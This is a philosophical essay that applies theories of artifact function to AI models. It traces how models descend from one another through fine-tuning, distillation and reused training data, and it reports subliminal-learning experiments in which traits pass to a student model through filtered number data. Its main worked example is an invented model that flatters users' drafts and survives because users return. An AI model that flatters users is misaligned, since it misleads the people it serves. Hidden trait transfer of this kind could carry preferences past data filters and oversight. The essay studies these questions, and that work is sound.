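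In many cases the critic is right. If a potter copies a raised rim because it keeps gravy off the table, the effect that explains the copying is the one she had in mind. But an effect can influence people's choices without their knowing it. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, gives a possible example with tools. People try out various shapes over many generations. One works better because it is better balanced, and they copy it more than the others until it becomes the norm. The shape's function is to balance the tool, even though nobody ever recognizes the role of balance.

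An intentionalist might answer that people did intend to have a good tool, and that each feature has the function of contributing to the intended use. Griffiths objects that this counts accidental contributions as functions. Eaton retells an example from Larry Wright, in which a small nut comes loose in an engine and lands where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut helps the engine do what people want, but adjusting valves isn't its function. The intentionalist could count only contributions that somebody intended, but that would exclude the tool's shape as well as the nut. The history of copying distinguishes the two cases, since people copied the shape because of its balance, and nobody put nuts in engines because of that accident.

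This argument seems right about a tool's features. It doesn't show that a whole tool can be for something nobody wants, because the balance served an aim people already had.

Effects that serve nobody's aim would be a harder case for the critic. The sociologist Robert Merton called an effect a latent function if it helps a social system adapt and people neither intend nor recognise it. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, although nobody in the tribe consciously intends it to.

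Merton's definition, though, makes a latent function a kind of system function, because it concerns what the pole does for the group, not why there are poles. Artiga adds that totem poles are reproduced because they strengthen identity, but he gives no evidence for this. Carvers may simply have done what their teachers did, or a family may have wanted to display its rank. Artiga's claim would be true if, for example, groups with poles held together while groups without them broke up, leaving mainly the children of carvers to carve new poles. The effect would then explain the copying even though nobody had chosen anything with that effect in mind. A latent function is a counterexample to the critic only if it has a history like this.

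Domesticated plants and animals provide better evidence, because their selection is easier to trace. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for what happens when people breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed. Someone who keeps pointers, for example, breeds from the best ones to get good dogs, and over many generations the breed changes. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep that their owners had bred only from the same original stock for more than fifty years. The flocks had come to look like different varieties, though neither owner had planned this.

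Unconscious selection shows less than its name suggests. The owner of the pointers doesn't intend to change the breed, but he does want dogs that point well, so he intends the pointing. He may not know which features make a dog good at pointing. According to Eaton, breeders produced the Basset Hound for tracking small game, and its long ears help by trapping scent. An owner who noticed only which dogs came home with a rabbit would have selected long ears for an effect he knew nothing about, as in the case of the balanced tool.

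Eaton uses such animals, which she calls living artifacts, to connect the functions of organs with those of tools. Breeders pick animals with the traits they want from a varied population and prevent the others from mating with them. She thinks this differs from natural selection only in degree. If long ears can get a function from breeding, a fork can get one from manufacturers who keep some designs and drop others.

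The later history of the Basset's ears gives the critic some support. The long ears restrict airflow and make infections more likely, and most American owners no longer hunt with Bassets, but breeders keep the ears long because people find them cute. Eaton concludes that the ears have a new function, although they haven't changed shape. People's wants had changed, but that alone didn't give the ears their new function. Wishing that long ears could predict rain would not have made that their function. The ears are for looking cute because they do look cute and breeders chose which dogs to mate for that reason.

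Human choices sometimes produce a function that nobody making them intended. The anthropologist Dan Sperber's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is seedless grapes. Fruit normally attracts animals that eat it and spread the seeds. Seedless fruit still attracts people, who spread the vines by other means, so Sperber thinks it has kept its biological function of getting an animal to spread the plant. Growers plant vines to have grapes to eat or sell, not so that the fruit will get people to spread the plant.

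Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who select for long tails because they falsely believe long tails make pigeons fly faster. He says the tail's artifact function is to make the pigeon faster, since the breeders believed it did, and its biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful. Millikan's definition seems to make fooling people a direct proper function, because earlier tails fooled breeders by being long, and that is why there are long tails now. The breeders did not intend this effect and would have chosen differently if they had known about it.

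Selection by people is an indirect form of intention only when the effect that influenced the choice is also the one the chooser had in mind.

### Theories that use both

Philosophers who accept some of these objections usually combine intention with history. Millikan keeps them as separate sources of function. Griffiths instead widens the idea of selection until it includes what goes on in a designer's head. In substance, he holds that F is a proper function of a feature of an artifact if and only if:

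- selection among alternatives explains why artifacts with that feature exist;
- the explanation has to mention F, because F made people more likely to reproduce the feature;
- the selection for F is recent enough that the feature isn't a vestige.

A vestige is a feature that people stopped selecting for its old use so long ago that it would have disappeared without a new one. Griffiths's examples include Maori pendants shaped like fish hooks and details of classical stone buildings that come from wooden construction.

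Intentions can play a role in selection because some of the alternatives may exist only in the designer's mind. A designer thinks of several possible designs and picks the one that seems most capable of doing the job. The range of alternatives is limited, much as it is in nature. For example, the winged keel was not among the designs that Maori canoe builders rejected, because nobody had thought of it.

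Griffiths uses imagined selection to explain the tapered tail of an old racing car. Designers intended the tail to reduce drag, but their theory of drag was false, and neither this tail nor any of the earlier tails it was developed from did so. Griffiths says that the tail was selected in a hypothetical environment made up of the designers' beliefs, where it did perform its function. By the same reasoning, a new invention can have a function before anyone has built a second one.

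This solution brings Griffiths's theory close to intentionalism. A broken can opener is for opening cans because earlier can openers opened them. The racing car's tail had no successful predecessors, but its designer expected it to succeed. If an expectation can replace a record of success, Griffiths's theory will usually assign the same functions as intentionalism to anything that somebody designed on purpose. History makes an independent difference only when people arrive at a feature by trial and error, as with the balanced tool.

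Houkes and Vermaas begin with how people use things. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define a use plan as a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal, including the handling of objects. To make coffee, for example, someone puts water in the pot and grounds in the filter. The letters of their ICE theory stand for intention, causal role and evolution. A person justifiably ascribes the function of doing F to an item, relative to a use plan and an account that supports it, if and only if:

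- I: the person believes that the item can do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because the item can do F;
- C: the person can justify these beliefs on the basis of the account;
- E: the person has passed on the plan and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

"Evolution" here means that people hand down a plan, so it has little to do with natural selection. A car has the function of carrying people, but not of making noise, because its designers selected it for a plan in which it carries people and passed that plan on to others. An object can also have different functions in different plans. Aspirin is a painkiller when people take a large dose now and then to relieve pain, and a blood thinner when they take a small dose daily to prevent heart trouble.

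The ICE theory also keeps functions close to what an object can physically do. *The physical connection* (2006) compares it with the view, common among engineers, that artifacts get their functions from their physical and chemical structure, and finds that the theory can reproduce this view for components. A tea bag doesn't have the function of taking anyone to the moon, because nobody can justify the belief that it would. Artiga thinks that requiring a justified belief is too strict. A phone with a ruined motherboard is still for making calls, though its owner has no reason to expect that it ever will. Houkes and Vermaas answer that it matters whether somebody could repair the phone. Artiga replies that an object could then gain or lose a function whenever someone invented a new kind of repair, which seems wrong.

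A more basic limitation is that, as Artiga notes, the theory mainly explains when people are justified in ascribing a function to an object, not what it takes for the object to have one. A buyer who trusts the designer may be justified in ascribing a function when an expert with better evidence would not be. The theory also excludes unintended effects. No carver believed that a totem pole would strengthen the group's identity or passed on a plan for using it that way, so under ICE this is not one of the pole's functions. That may suit engineers, who work with plans, but it is a serious gap in a theory for anthropologists.

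Artiga's Dual-Aspect Theory makes room for such effects. It states what it takes for an effect F of an artifact to be a paradigm case, meaning a central example, of a function. F is a paradigm case if and only if:

- the artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F;
- somebody with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

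An effect that meets only one of these conditions is a marginal function, and an effect that meets neither isn't an artifact function. Driving nails meets both conditions for a hammer. People intend amulets to protect against the evil eye, but no amulet has been copied for doing so. Artiga thinks that the totem pole has been copied for strengthening the group's identity, but that people don't intend it to do this. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither condition.

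The control requirement prevents idle thoughts from creating functions. Someone who sits at home and decides that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest doesn't give it that function. But Artiga interprets control broadly. If a gardener knows that a neighbour is allergic to some wild plants and deliberately leaves them uncut, the plants acquire the function of annoying the neighbour.

Artiga regards this as a theory of one property that has more and less typical examples. A penguin is a bird although it doesn't fly, and calling it an atypical bird doesn't create a new sense of the word. He prefers this to Millikan's theory, which gives an umbrella two functions with the same content, one from its ancestors and one from its maker. But counting two functions isn't obviously a problem. The two sources can give an object different functions, as they did with the phonograph, and a theory that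 records them separately makes the difference easy to describe.

The second condition faces a stronger objection. Artiga lets a user's intention create a marginal function, so if someone means to turn a screw with a coin, the coin is marginally for turning screws. But a coin that is too thick for the screw isn't a bad coin, so most uses of this sort don't create a proper function. Millikan avoids the difficulty by treating such a purpose as a function of the user's behaviour. Artiga could similarly count only the intentions of designers and producers, but he would then have to give up some functions he wants to keep, such as that of a seashell that someone blows as a horn.

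His reasons for calling some functions marginal are also uneven. He says that an amulet's function explains hardly any of its features. That seems wrong for an eye-shaped charm against the evil eye, since its function helps explain its shape. He calls the totem pole's function marginal partly because the people who use the pole probably don't know about it. But if totem poles exist because they strengthen the group, that function explains a good deal about them, even if people's ignorance of it makes it harder to discover.

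### Four cases from AI

These philosophers developed their theories for zippers, amulets and cars. The table applies them to four invented cases from AI:

- A new model turns speech into sign-language animation, which no earlier model could do. Its developers designed it for this, but it doesn't work well yet.
- A detector is supposed to tell whether a pupil or a language model wrote an essay. Suppose that no version has ever been able to, although its designers believed otherwise and schools keep ordering it.
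- A model praises its users' drafts, and the praise led to the copying of earlier models without anyone noticing or intending it.
- A developer intends a tutoring model to make pupils curious, without any evidence that it will. No version ever has, and schools order new versions because they mark homework.

The detector may also have a function its designers didn't intend. If schools order it because it reassures parents, and programmers copy it because it sells, then both Millikan's and Preston's theories imply that its function is to reassure parents. It resembles the pigeon's tail in that the schools might stop ordering it if they knew the truth.

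Every function in the table is marginal under Artiga's theory, because none of the cases combines an intention with a record of success. An established translation model would be a paradigm case if its developers built it to translate and copied earlier models because those translated well. The praise is the only one of the four effects that nobody intends, and it lacks a function only under the ICE theory.

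| Case | Millikan | Preston | Griffiths | Houkes and Vermaas (ICE) | Artiga |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first model that turns speech into sign language | Derived proper function | No proper function yet | Proper function, if the designers chose this design because they expected it to work | Function for anyone who can justify the belief that it works and has passed on or received the use plan | Marginal function |
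| A detector that has never detected anything | Detecting is a derived proper function, but not a direct one | Detecting is not a proper function on her 2003 view, but can be one on her later criterion | Proper function, because it worked in the designers' imagined environment | Function for a buyer with good reason to trust the designer, but not for an expert who knows that it fails | Marginal function |
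| Praise that led to copying but that nobody intended | Direct proper function | Proper function | Proper function | No function | Marginal function |
| Curiosity that the developer intended but never produced | Derived proper function | No proper function | Proper function only if the designers chose a feature because they expected this effect | No function, because nobody can justify the belief | Marginal function |

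## What is copied from one AI model to the next

In the invented case of a model that praises its users' drafts, the praise can have a direct proper function only if it was copied from earlier models to later ones. By Millikan's definition of copying, this means the praise in the later models would have been different if it had been different in the earlier ones. Millikan was not writing about AI models, and some of the ways developers make new models from old ones meet her definition better than others.

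### Copied and altered weights

A company with many users loads the same file of weights onto thousands of machines. If one number in the original file had been different, it would have been different on every machine, so these copies meet the definition as clearly as photocopies do. They inherit everything that the weights determine. Their answers still vary, because the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, and because users type different things. But ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a copy made tomorrow won't be affected by today's conversations. Whether we call these many models or one model running in many places matters little, because a developer can't select among identical copies.

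Most of a model's descendants differ from it. Fine-tuning takes an existing model's weights and trains them further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with answers. Developers can also leave the existing weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, used alongside them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, so the result has several parents. The new model inherits whatever these changes leave in place. A particular trait may be lost, and developers often fine-tune a model to remove one.

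Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Uploaders can record which model theirs came from, and these records link the models into family trees. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants. Developers made eighteen of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, but the tree still reached five generations.

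Laufer and colleagues measured how alike related models are by comparing the text that accompanies each one, which includes a descriptive page called a model card and tags for licence, languages and task. They scored two models as similar if their texts shared terms, giving rare terms more weight. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random. However, two fine-tunes of the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, leaving each fine-tune closer to the parent than to the other fine-tune. The researchers infer that changes happen fast and tend to go in the same direction.

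Parent and child models had different licences in 15 percent of about 320,000 pairs and different tasks in 23 percent. When the licences were put in a single order, running roughly from restrictive to permissive, 84 percent of licence changes followed it. Fine-tunes also listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English only, and their model cards were about half as long.

These figures describe labels, though, which aren't part of the model. Anyone can upload the same weights under a new licence. Some of the likeness between siblings also doesn't come from the parent, just as the whiteness of a photocopy in Millikan's example comes from the paper in the machine and not from the original. About 30 percent of derived models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues trace to the software packages that developers use for fine-tuning.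 Two siblings with this wording got it from the package and would have had it whatever their parent's card was like. The study is much better evidence of which models were built from which than of what the new models inherited, and it misses any descent that uploaders didn't record.

### Ancestry and brand names

Comparing what models write is a more direct way to study the models themselves. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method that geneticists use to trace how populations are related. They treated an unfinished text as a gene and the models' continuations of it as the gene's variants. To make these texts, they took lines from collections of mathematics and code and cut each off between the 20th and 100th character. They settled on 128 texts, which each model continued 32 times. For models that divide words into tokens differently, they compared only the first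 four characters of each continuation. Very predictable texts, such as "May the force be with", don't help to distinguish models, because every model continues them in the same way.

The similarity of two models A and B is then

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(t|c) · P_B(t|c) / √( Σ P_A(t|c)² · Σ P_B(t|c)² )

where P_A(t|c) is the share of A's attempts at text c that gave continuation t, and each sum runs over all the texts and continuations. S is 1 if the two models give the same continuations in the same proportions, and 0 if they never coincide. The distance between them is −log S, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from the distances.

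Yax and colleagues checked the method on models descended from Mistral 7B, whose developers had disclosed the ancestry. The method recovered the true tree from five of the latest descendants when it used mathematical texts. With code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped each family together. Yax and colleagues also used it to compare quantized models with their originals, and found that larger models stayed closer to their originals when quantized.

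But models can resemble one another because they learned from a common source, even if none is a copy of another. The method mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different developers. Yax and colleagues explain that each had learned from a version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Similar ability might also make models alike. Yax and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in models' test scores from how alike the models were, even for families they had left out when fitting the predictor. Closed chat models are harder to compare because the companies' software adds its own text to whatever the researcher sends, so two models may not be continuing the same text.

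A shared brand name is even weaker evidence. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B have almost the same name, but they have different numbers of weights, and Hugging Face lists each as a base model with no parent. Laufer and colleagues therefore count them as founders of separate families. The two may well share data and methods, but confirming that would require records of how the developer made them. A company could also abandon a design, collect new data and give the new model the old name with a higher number, copying little except the name. Conversely, OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha both descend from Mistral 7B, though neither has "Mistral" in its name.

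### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student inherits the teacher's behaviour, but its weights, size and design may all differ. A trait they share may not have been copied. If both models name Paris as the capital of France, for example, the student may have learned this from web pages instead. To show copying, one needs to compare the student with a second student whose teacher lacks the trait.

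Alex Cloud and colleagues included such a comparison in experiments that they first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, and they called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment in these steps:

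- They instructed a model to love a certain animal, say pandas, which made it the teacher.
- The teacher continued thousands of sequences of numbers.
- A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, leaving 10,000 sequences.
- They trained a student, which started from the same model without the instruction, on these sequences.
- They trained a control student on sequences from a model that had received no instruction.
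- They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

In Qwen2.5-7B, students named several of the animals more often than the control students did. The experiments also covered politicians. When the teacher favored Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for a control student. A statistical test could barely distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so a developer who inspected the data would probably have noticed nothing.

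The control student shows what the student would have been like if the teacher had been different, as Millikan's definition requires. When the control student almost never names Trump and the student names him most of the time, the student has copied the teacher's preference. But the definition also requires that the student would have matched the teacher across some range of traits, and here the results are inconsistent. Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

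A student can acquire a trait that its teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests with thirty colours, a teacher's preference for one colour could make the student more likely to name another, and that the colours fell into clusters. The student's preference then depends on the teacher's but doesn't match it, so the student hasn't reproduced the teacher's preference in Millikan's sense.

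Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count letters in words with 97.6 percent accuracy and then answered thousands of general instructions. A student trained on these answers counted letters 16.8 percentage points more accurately than the base model, and 32.5 points more accurately when training changed only one type of weight in both teacher and student. A control student trained on the base model's answers didn't improve.

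Cloud and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Further training moves the teacher's weights in some direction. Under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights in a similar direction. The student therefore picks up other changes in the teacher, including the fondness for pandas.

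If this is right, the effect should be weak or absent between unrelated models, and in several tests it was. The letter-counting skill didn't pass to a student from another base model, which scored 9.5 percent against 9.3 percent for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models, mainly from the Pythia family, and varied what teacher and student had in common. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical size of the increase among only those students.

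| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

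In every row, more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so the effect doesn't require teacher and student to share their starting weights. But it is far stronger when they are the same model. It also depends on which of the two models is the teacher, and some versions of a model work well as teachers but poorly as students.

A more basic dispute is whether the effect depends on a particular training technique. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training an adapter. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with adapters of medium capacity and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany every conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent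 with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent without them. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights. LoRA is therefore not necessary, but the effect looks too fragile to assume that it happens whenever one model learns from another.

If a teacher model's answers praise the user's draft, a student model distilled from those answers learns to praise as well. This should also work between models from different companies, since the trait is in the text itself and doesn't need a hidden channel. The subliminal experiments suggest that filtering out every word of praise may still not remove the trait, at least when the new model starts from the old one's weights.

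### Successors trained from scratch

A developer who starts a new model from random weights may still reuse the old model's training software, collected text, raters' judgements and written guidelines on how the model should behave. The new model's individual weights then have no counterparts in the old one. Suppose both models refuse to explain how to make a poison because the developer trained both on the same guidelines. The new model's refusals aren't copies of the old model's, because they depend on the guidelines and would have been the same if the old model had never existed.

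This doesn't rule out a direct proper function, because the two models could form a higher-order family as hearts do, with training software, data and guidelines in place of genes. The software, data and guidelines would then need to have the function of producing models that behave in a certain way. That is plausible if developers reuse them because they produced such models before, but less plausible if a file is still in use only because nobody has replaced it yet.

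The comparison with genes also suggests that accidents of one training run shouldn't carry over to a successor trained from scratch, just as a child doesn't inherit a scar on its mother's heart. The Pythia models with different starting weights and data order were trained with much the same recipe, yet preferences passed between them only faintly. This suggests that the recipe doesn't fix the internal details that carry a hidden preference.

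Whether the successor to the model that praises drafts will also praise them therefore depends on where the praise came from. If raters preferred flattering answers and the developer uses their ratings again, the successor will probably flatter too. If the praise was an accident of the old model's training run, it will probably disappear, unless the successor also learns from the old model's answers.

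Developers sometimes have an earlier model write training examples for its successor. This is distillation, and what the successor can inherit depends on what the examples contain. Something similar can happen unintentionally when people post models' answers online and a company trains its next model on text gathered from the web. That model could then inherit habits of phrasing from a competitor's product, which would not appear in any record of base models.

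Code is different, because if an earlier model writes part of the software that trains the next one, the new model depends on the old one but needn't resemble it. If a mistake in the old model's code discards most of the French text, the new model will be bad at French, however good the old model was. Similarly, a clock isn't a copy of the lathe that cut its parts. The new model could still get a derived function from the old one, but only if the old model already has the function of producing such successors, which would have to be shown separately.

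### Words have a longer history

A language model also copies words, which are much older than any AI model. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that a model's sentences are meaningful. His question comes from an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace the shape of a sentence about Nero and Rome. The ant hasn't used the sentence, and some people think a language model hasn't used its sentences either.

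In Millikan's theory, a word or a grammatical form has a lineage, because people learn it from others who used it. They keep using it partly because it does something for both speaker and hearer, and Millikan calls this its stabilizing function. For example, the function of a statement is to give the hearer a true belief, and the function of a command is to get the hearer to comply. If hearers never complied, speakers would stop giving commands. A particular statement keeps its function even if nobody believes it, and the speaker doesn't need to have any particular thought in mind.

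Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same lineages. A language model is trained on an enormous record of people using words for their purposes. Those purposes affect where words occur, and the model's predictions reflect this, so a word's function helps explain why the model produces it on a given occasion. The ant's marks, by contrast, match the sentence by coincidence, so the function of the words does not help explain the marks. Grindrod also denies that function helps explain the output of a bigram model, which picks each word based only on the word before it, because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use a word.

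That contrast is hard to draw from the theory of copying alone. The bigram program also gets its words from human writing, where they appear because they had been useful to people. Even a photocopy of a letter contains words with their usual functions, though the photocopier analyses nothing. Grindrod can reply that he is asking when something uses a sentence meaningfully, not just when words on a page have functions. But then the two programs seem to differ only in degree. Copying from human language is probably enough to support the narrower claim that a model's words have inherited functions.

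None of this gives the model a function. When a photocopier reproduces a love letter, the words keep their functions, but the photocopier's own function still comes from the history of photocopiers. People copied words from one another because of what the words did. Developers copy models from other models, perhaps for quite different reasons, so a model need not have the functions of the words it produces.

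Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model any function that involves the world beyond language, which many philosophers think a mind would need. The same kind of training could teach a model to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that post-training can supply such a function, for instance when raters reward true answers. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage should make the difference, since pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. His reply isn't convincing on a historical theory, because how much a stage adds to a model's abilities doesn't settle which effects explain why the model exists. The rim of a plate can have a function even if the potter shaped it in the last few seconds of work.

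When a model tells a user that a draft is excellent, the sentence's function is to make the user believe it. The sentence has this function because of how people have used such sentences, and would have it even if this were the first model ever made. Whether the model's habit of praising has the function of bringing users back depends on why developers kept and copied the models that praised.

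## When selection turns an effect into a function

Suppose the model that praises its users' drafts also writes very long answers. Its developer keeps it and builds on it, and after ten releases every model in the lineage is both flattering and long-winded. If people came back for the praise and put up with the length, then the praise, but not the length, helped both traits persist.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober explained this difference with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Discs with holes divide the tube into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls fall all the way down. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are. Shaking the tube selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because the smallest balls would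 still reach the bottom if someone painted them red. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness.

Most etiological theories of function rely on "selection for". An effect is a selected effect if it caused its bearers to leave more copies than their rivals, or to last longer. It is a by-product if it spread along with a selected effect without causing the spread. Pumping is a selected effect of hearts, and thumping is a by-product. In the invented case, bringing users back is a selected effect of the model's habits, and filling their screens is a by-product. Counting the models that have each effect wouldn't reveal the difference, because every model has both.

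Even when a trait is selected for, it usually has several effects, each leading to the next. A model's habit of praising users pleases them, so they return, and their return visits persuade the developer to build on the model. All of these effects helped the habit spread, so each has a claim to be its function. Similarly, a heart squeezes, which moves blood, which carries oxygen. It seems harmless to say that a trait has both immediate and more remote functions, as long as one specifies which has failed. Praise that still pleases users but no longer brings them back performs the first function but not the second.

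### What the Price equation can measure

George Price, an American who took up population genetics in London, published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in a trait between generations into two parts:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait each parent has, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the mean number of successors. Δz is the average difference in the trait between a parent's successors and the parent, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance term measures selection, and Cov(w, z) is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The other term measures how far successors differ from their parents, which for AI models includes any changes engineers make.

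In a hypothetical group of four models, z is each model's agreeableness, measured as the share of test questions on which it sides with the user. The engineers want less agreeable models, so they make z 0.1 lower in each successor than in its predecessor.

| Model | Agreeableness | Successors | Agreeableness of each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
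| D | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 |

The four models have a mean agreeableness of 0.50 and leave one successor each on average. The covariance is the mean of w times z, minus the product of the two means:

(0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.6) / 4 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15

The engineers' changes contribute:

(0 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2) / 4 = −0.10

Together these make +0.05, which matches the rise in the mean from 0.50 to 0.55, as the four successors score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. The engineers removed two thirds of the agreeableness that selection had added, but anyone who compared only the two means would see a slight rise and might conclude that the engineers hadn't done anything about agreeableness.

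Suppose that the answers of models A to D average 200, 400, 600 and 800 words, and that the engineers cut 100 words from every successor's average. Selection then adds 150 words, redesign removes 100, and the mean rises from 500 to 550. The equation fits length as well as it fits agreeableness. It would do so whether customers had chosen these models for their agreeableness, their length or something nobody measured, because it is true of any set of parents and successors, whatever caused the numbers. The equation therefore can't identify a function by itself. It can't show whether agreeableness was selected for, like the size of the balls, and length came along with it, like their colour, or the other way round.

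More data would help only if some models flattered users without giving long answers, or the reverse. A developer could build one model that gives short, flattering answers and another that gives long, critical ones, then compare how many users each retains. That would be good evidence of what users respond to now. But the function depends on what led people to copy the earlier models, and users' tastes may have changed since then.

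Price was looking for a general account of selection, and some researchers have adapted his equation to human culture. In *Cultural Selection* (2024), Lewens doubts that it suits culture well. The equation requires separating how many successors a thing has from how closely they resemble it, and Lewens argues that this is hard to do for ideas and techniques that people learn from one another.

The same difficulty affects AI models, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose one of model D's two successors started from fresh weights, and its developers used some answers written by D and some ratings collected for C. If we count it as a successor of C instead, C has two successors and D has one. Selection then contributes +0.10 and redesign −0.05. The mean still rises by 0.05 and the models are the same, but selection's contribution is a third smaller because we assigned one model a different parent.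 Such decisions are hard to avoid when a new model takes its weights, data and methods from different sources.

Part of Lewens's doubt comes from cultural attraction, the tendency of people to reshape what they learn in similar ways. Researchers often distinguish a California School, which emphasizes cultural selection, from a Paris School, which emphasizes attraction, and Lewens thinks the two complement each other. Something like attraction could happen to models. If raters everywhere prefer agreeable answers, new models will move towards agreeableness whatever their parent models were like, and inheritance will explain little of the resemblance between generations.

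Lewens also stresses how much people contribute by thinking. Tukanoan people in Amazonia make a bread called casabe from poisonous manioc and wait two days before they consider it ready to cook. Preparing manioc has become a standard example of a technique that improves through imitation without anybody seeing why it works. Lewens replies that blind imitation can't explain how people came up with such techniques. He thinks judicious learning and a general taste for fermented food played a larger part.

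Engineers also redesign models, which affects how to read the equation. Suppose they notice that model D retains users best, and they make the successors of A, B and C as agreeable as D. If every model leaves one successor, the covariance, which measures selection, is zero, and the whole increase in agreeableness appears as redesign. Yet the later models are agreeable because of what D's agreeableness did, and on Millikan's theory that kind of history gives a trait a function. The covariance can therefore be zero when a trait has a function, and it can be large when the trait is a by-product.

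### Does one company's series have rivals?

Shaking a tube that holds only one ball selects nothing. A company that retires each model before releasing the next may seem to be in the same position, because it never has more than one model to choose from.

Etiological theories differ on whether a trait must have been selected over alternatives to have a function. In 1998, the philosopher David Buller divided them into strong and weak theories. On a strong theory, a trait has the function of doing F only if selection favoured it over alternatives because it did F. Buller preferred a weak theory, which essentially requires only that earlier instances of the trait did F, that this helped their bearers to reproduce, and that the trait exists now partly for that reason. On this theory, a trait can have a function even if there was never a rival without it.

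Suppose a company's first model ends every answer with a question. Users reply to the questions and keep paying, and their fees fund the next model, which inherits the habit. On the weak theory, the questions have the function of keeping users talking, but on a strong theory they don't, because nobody has built a version without them. If an engineer then builds one, and the company drops it because users leave, the questions have a function from then on, according to a strong theory. It seems odd that they gain a function because a different model failed, when they are doing what they did before.

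A defender of the strong theory can reply that, until then, selection had explained nothing about the habit of asking questions. The second model had the habit because somebody had put it in the first and nobody had removed it. This reply would be right if the company could have done as well without the habit. But the weak theory also requires that the habit helped the series continue, so it doesn't give functions to features that were merely left alone. The weak theory seems better for a series without rivals, although its claims are harder to support there because nobody has seen what happens when the habit is missing.

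Most companies have rival models to choose from. They reject some candidates before release, and customers can switch to another company's model. An old model and its replacement can also be rivals, but replacement alone doesn't make them so, just as animals that outlive their parents haven't necessarily outcompeted them. If the company would have retired the old model in March regardless, neither model's behavior explains the change. The company was choosing between them if it would have kept the old model had the new one lost customers. Griffiths would go further and count alternatives that existed only in the designers' minds as rivals.

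*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) explains what makes two things rivals as part of Garson's generalized theory of function. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. Neurons don't have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. A baby may find that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one, and so keep the piercing cry. The theory gives functions to both the neuron and the cry.

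Without some limit, the theory would also imply that rocks have functions. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but a rock that erodes isn't malfunctioning. Garson used to answer that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that rocks scattered on a beach don't do this. Karen Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind one another down. Garson replied that each rock affects only its neighbours. Other critics then described rockfalls and rock tumblers, in which every rock hits many others.

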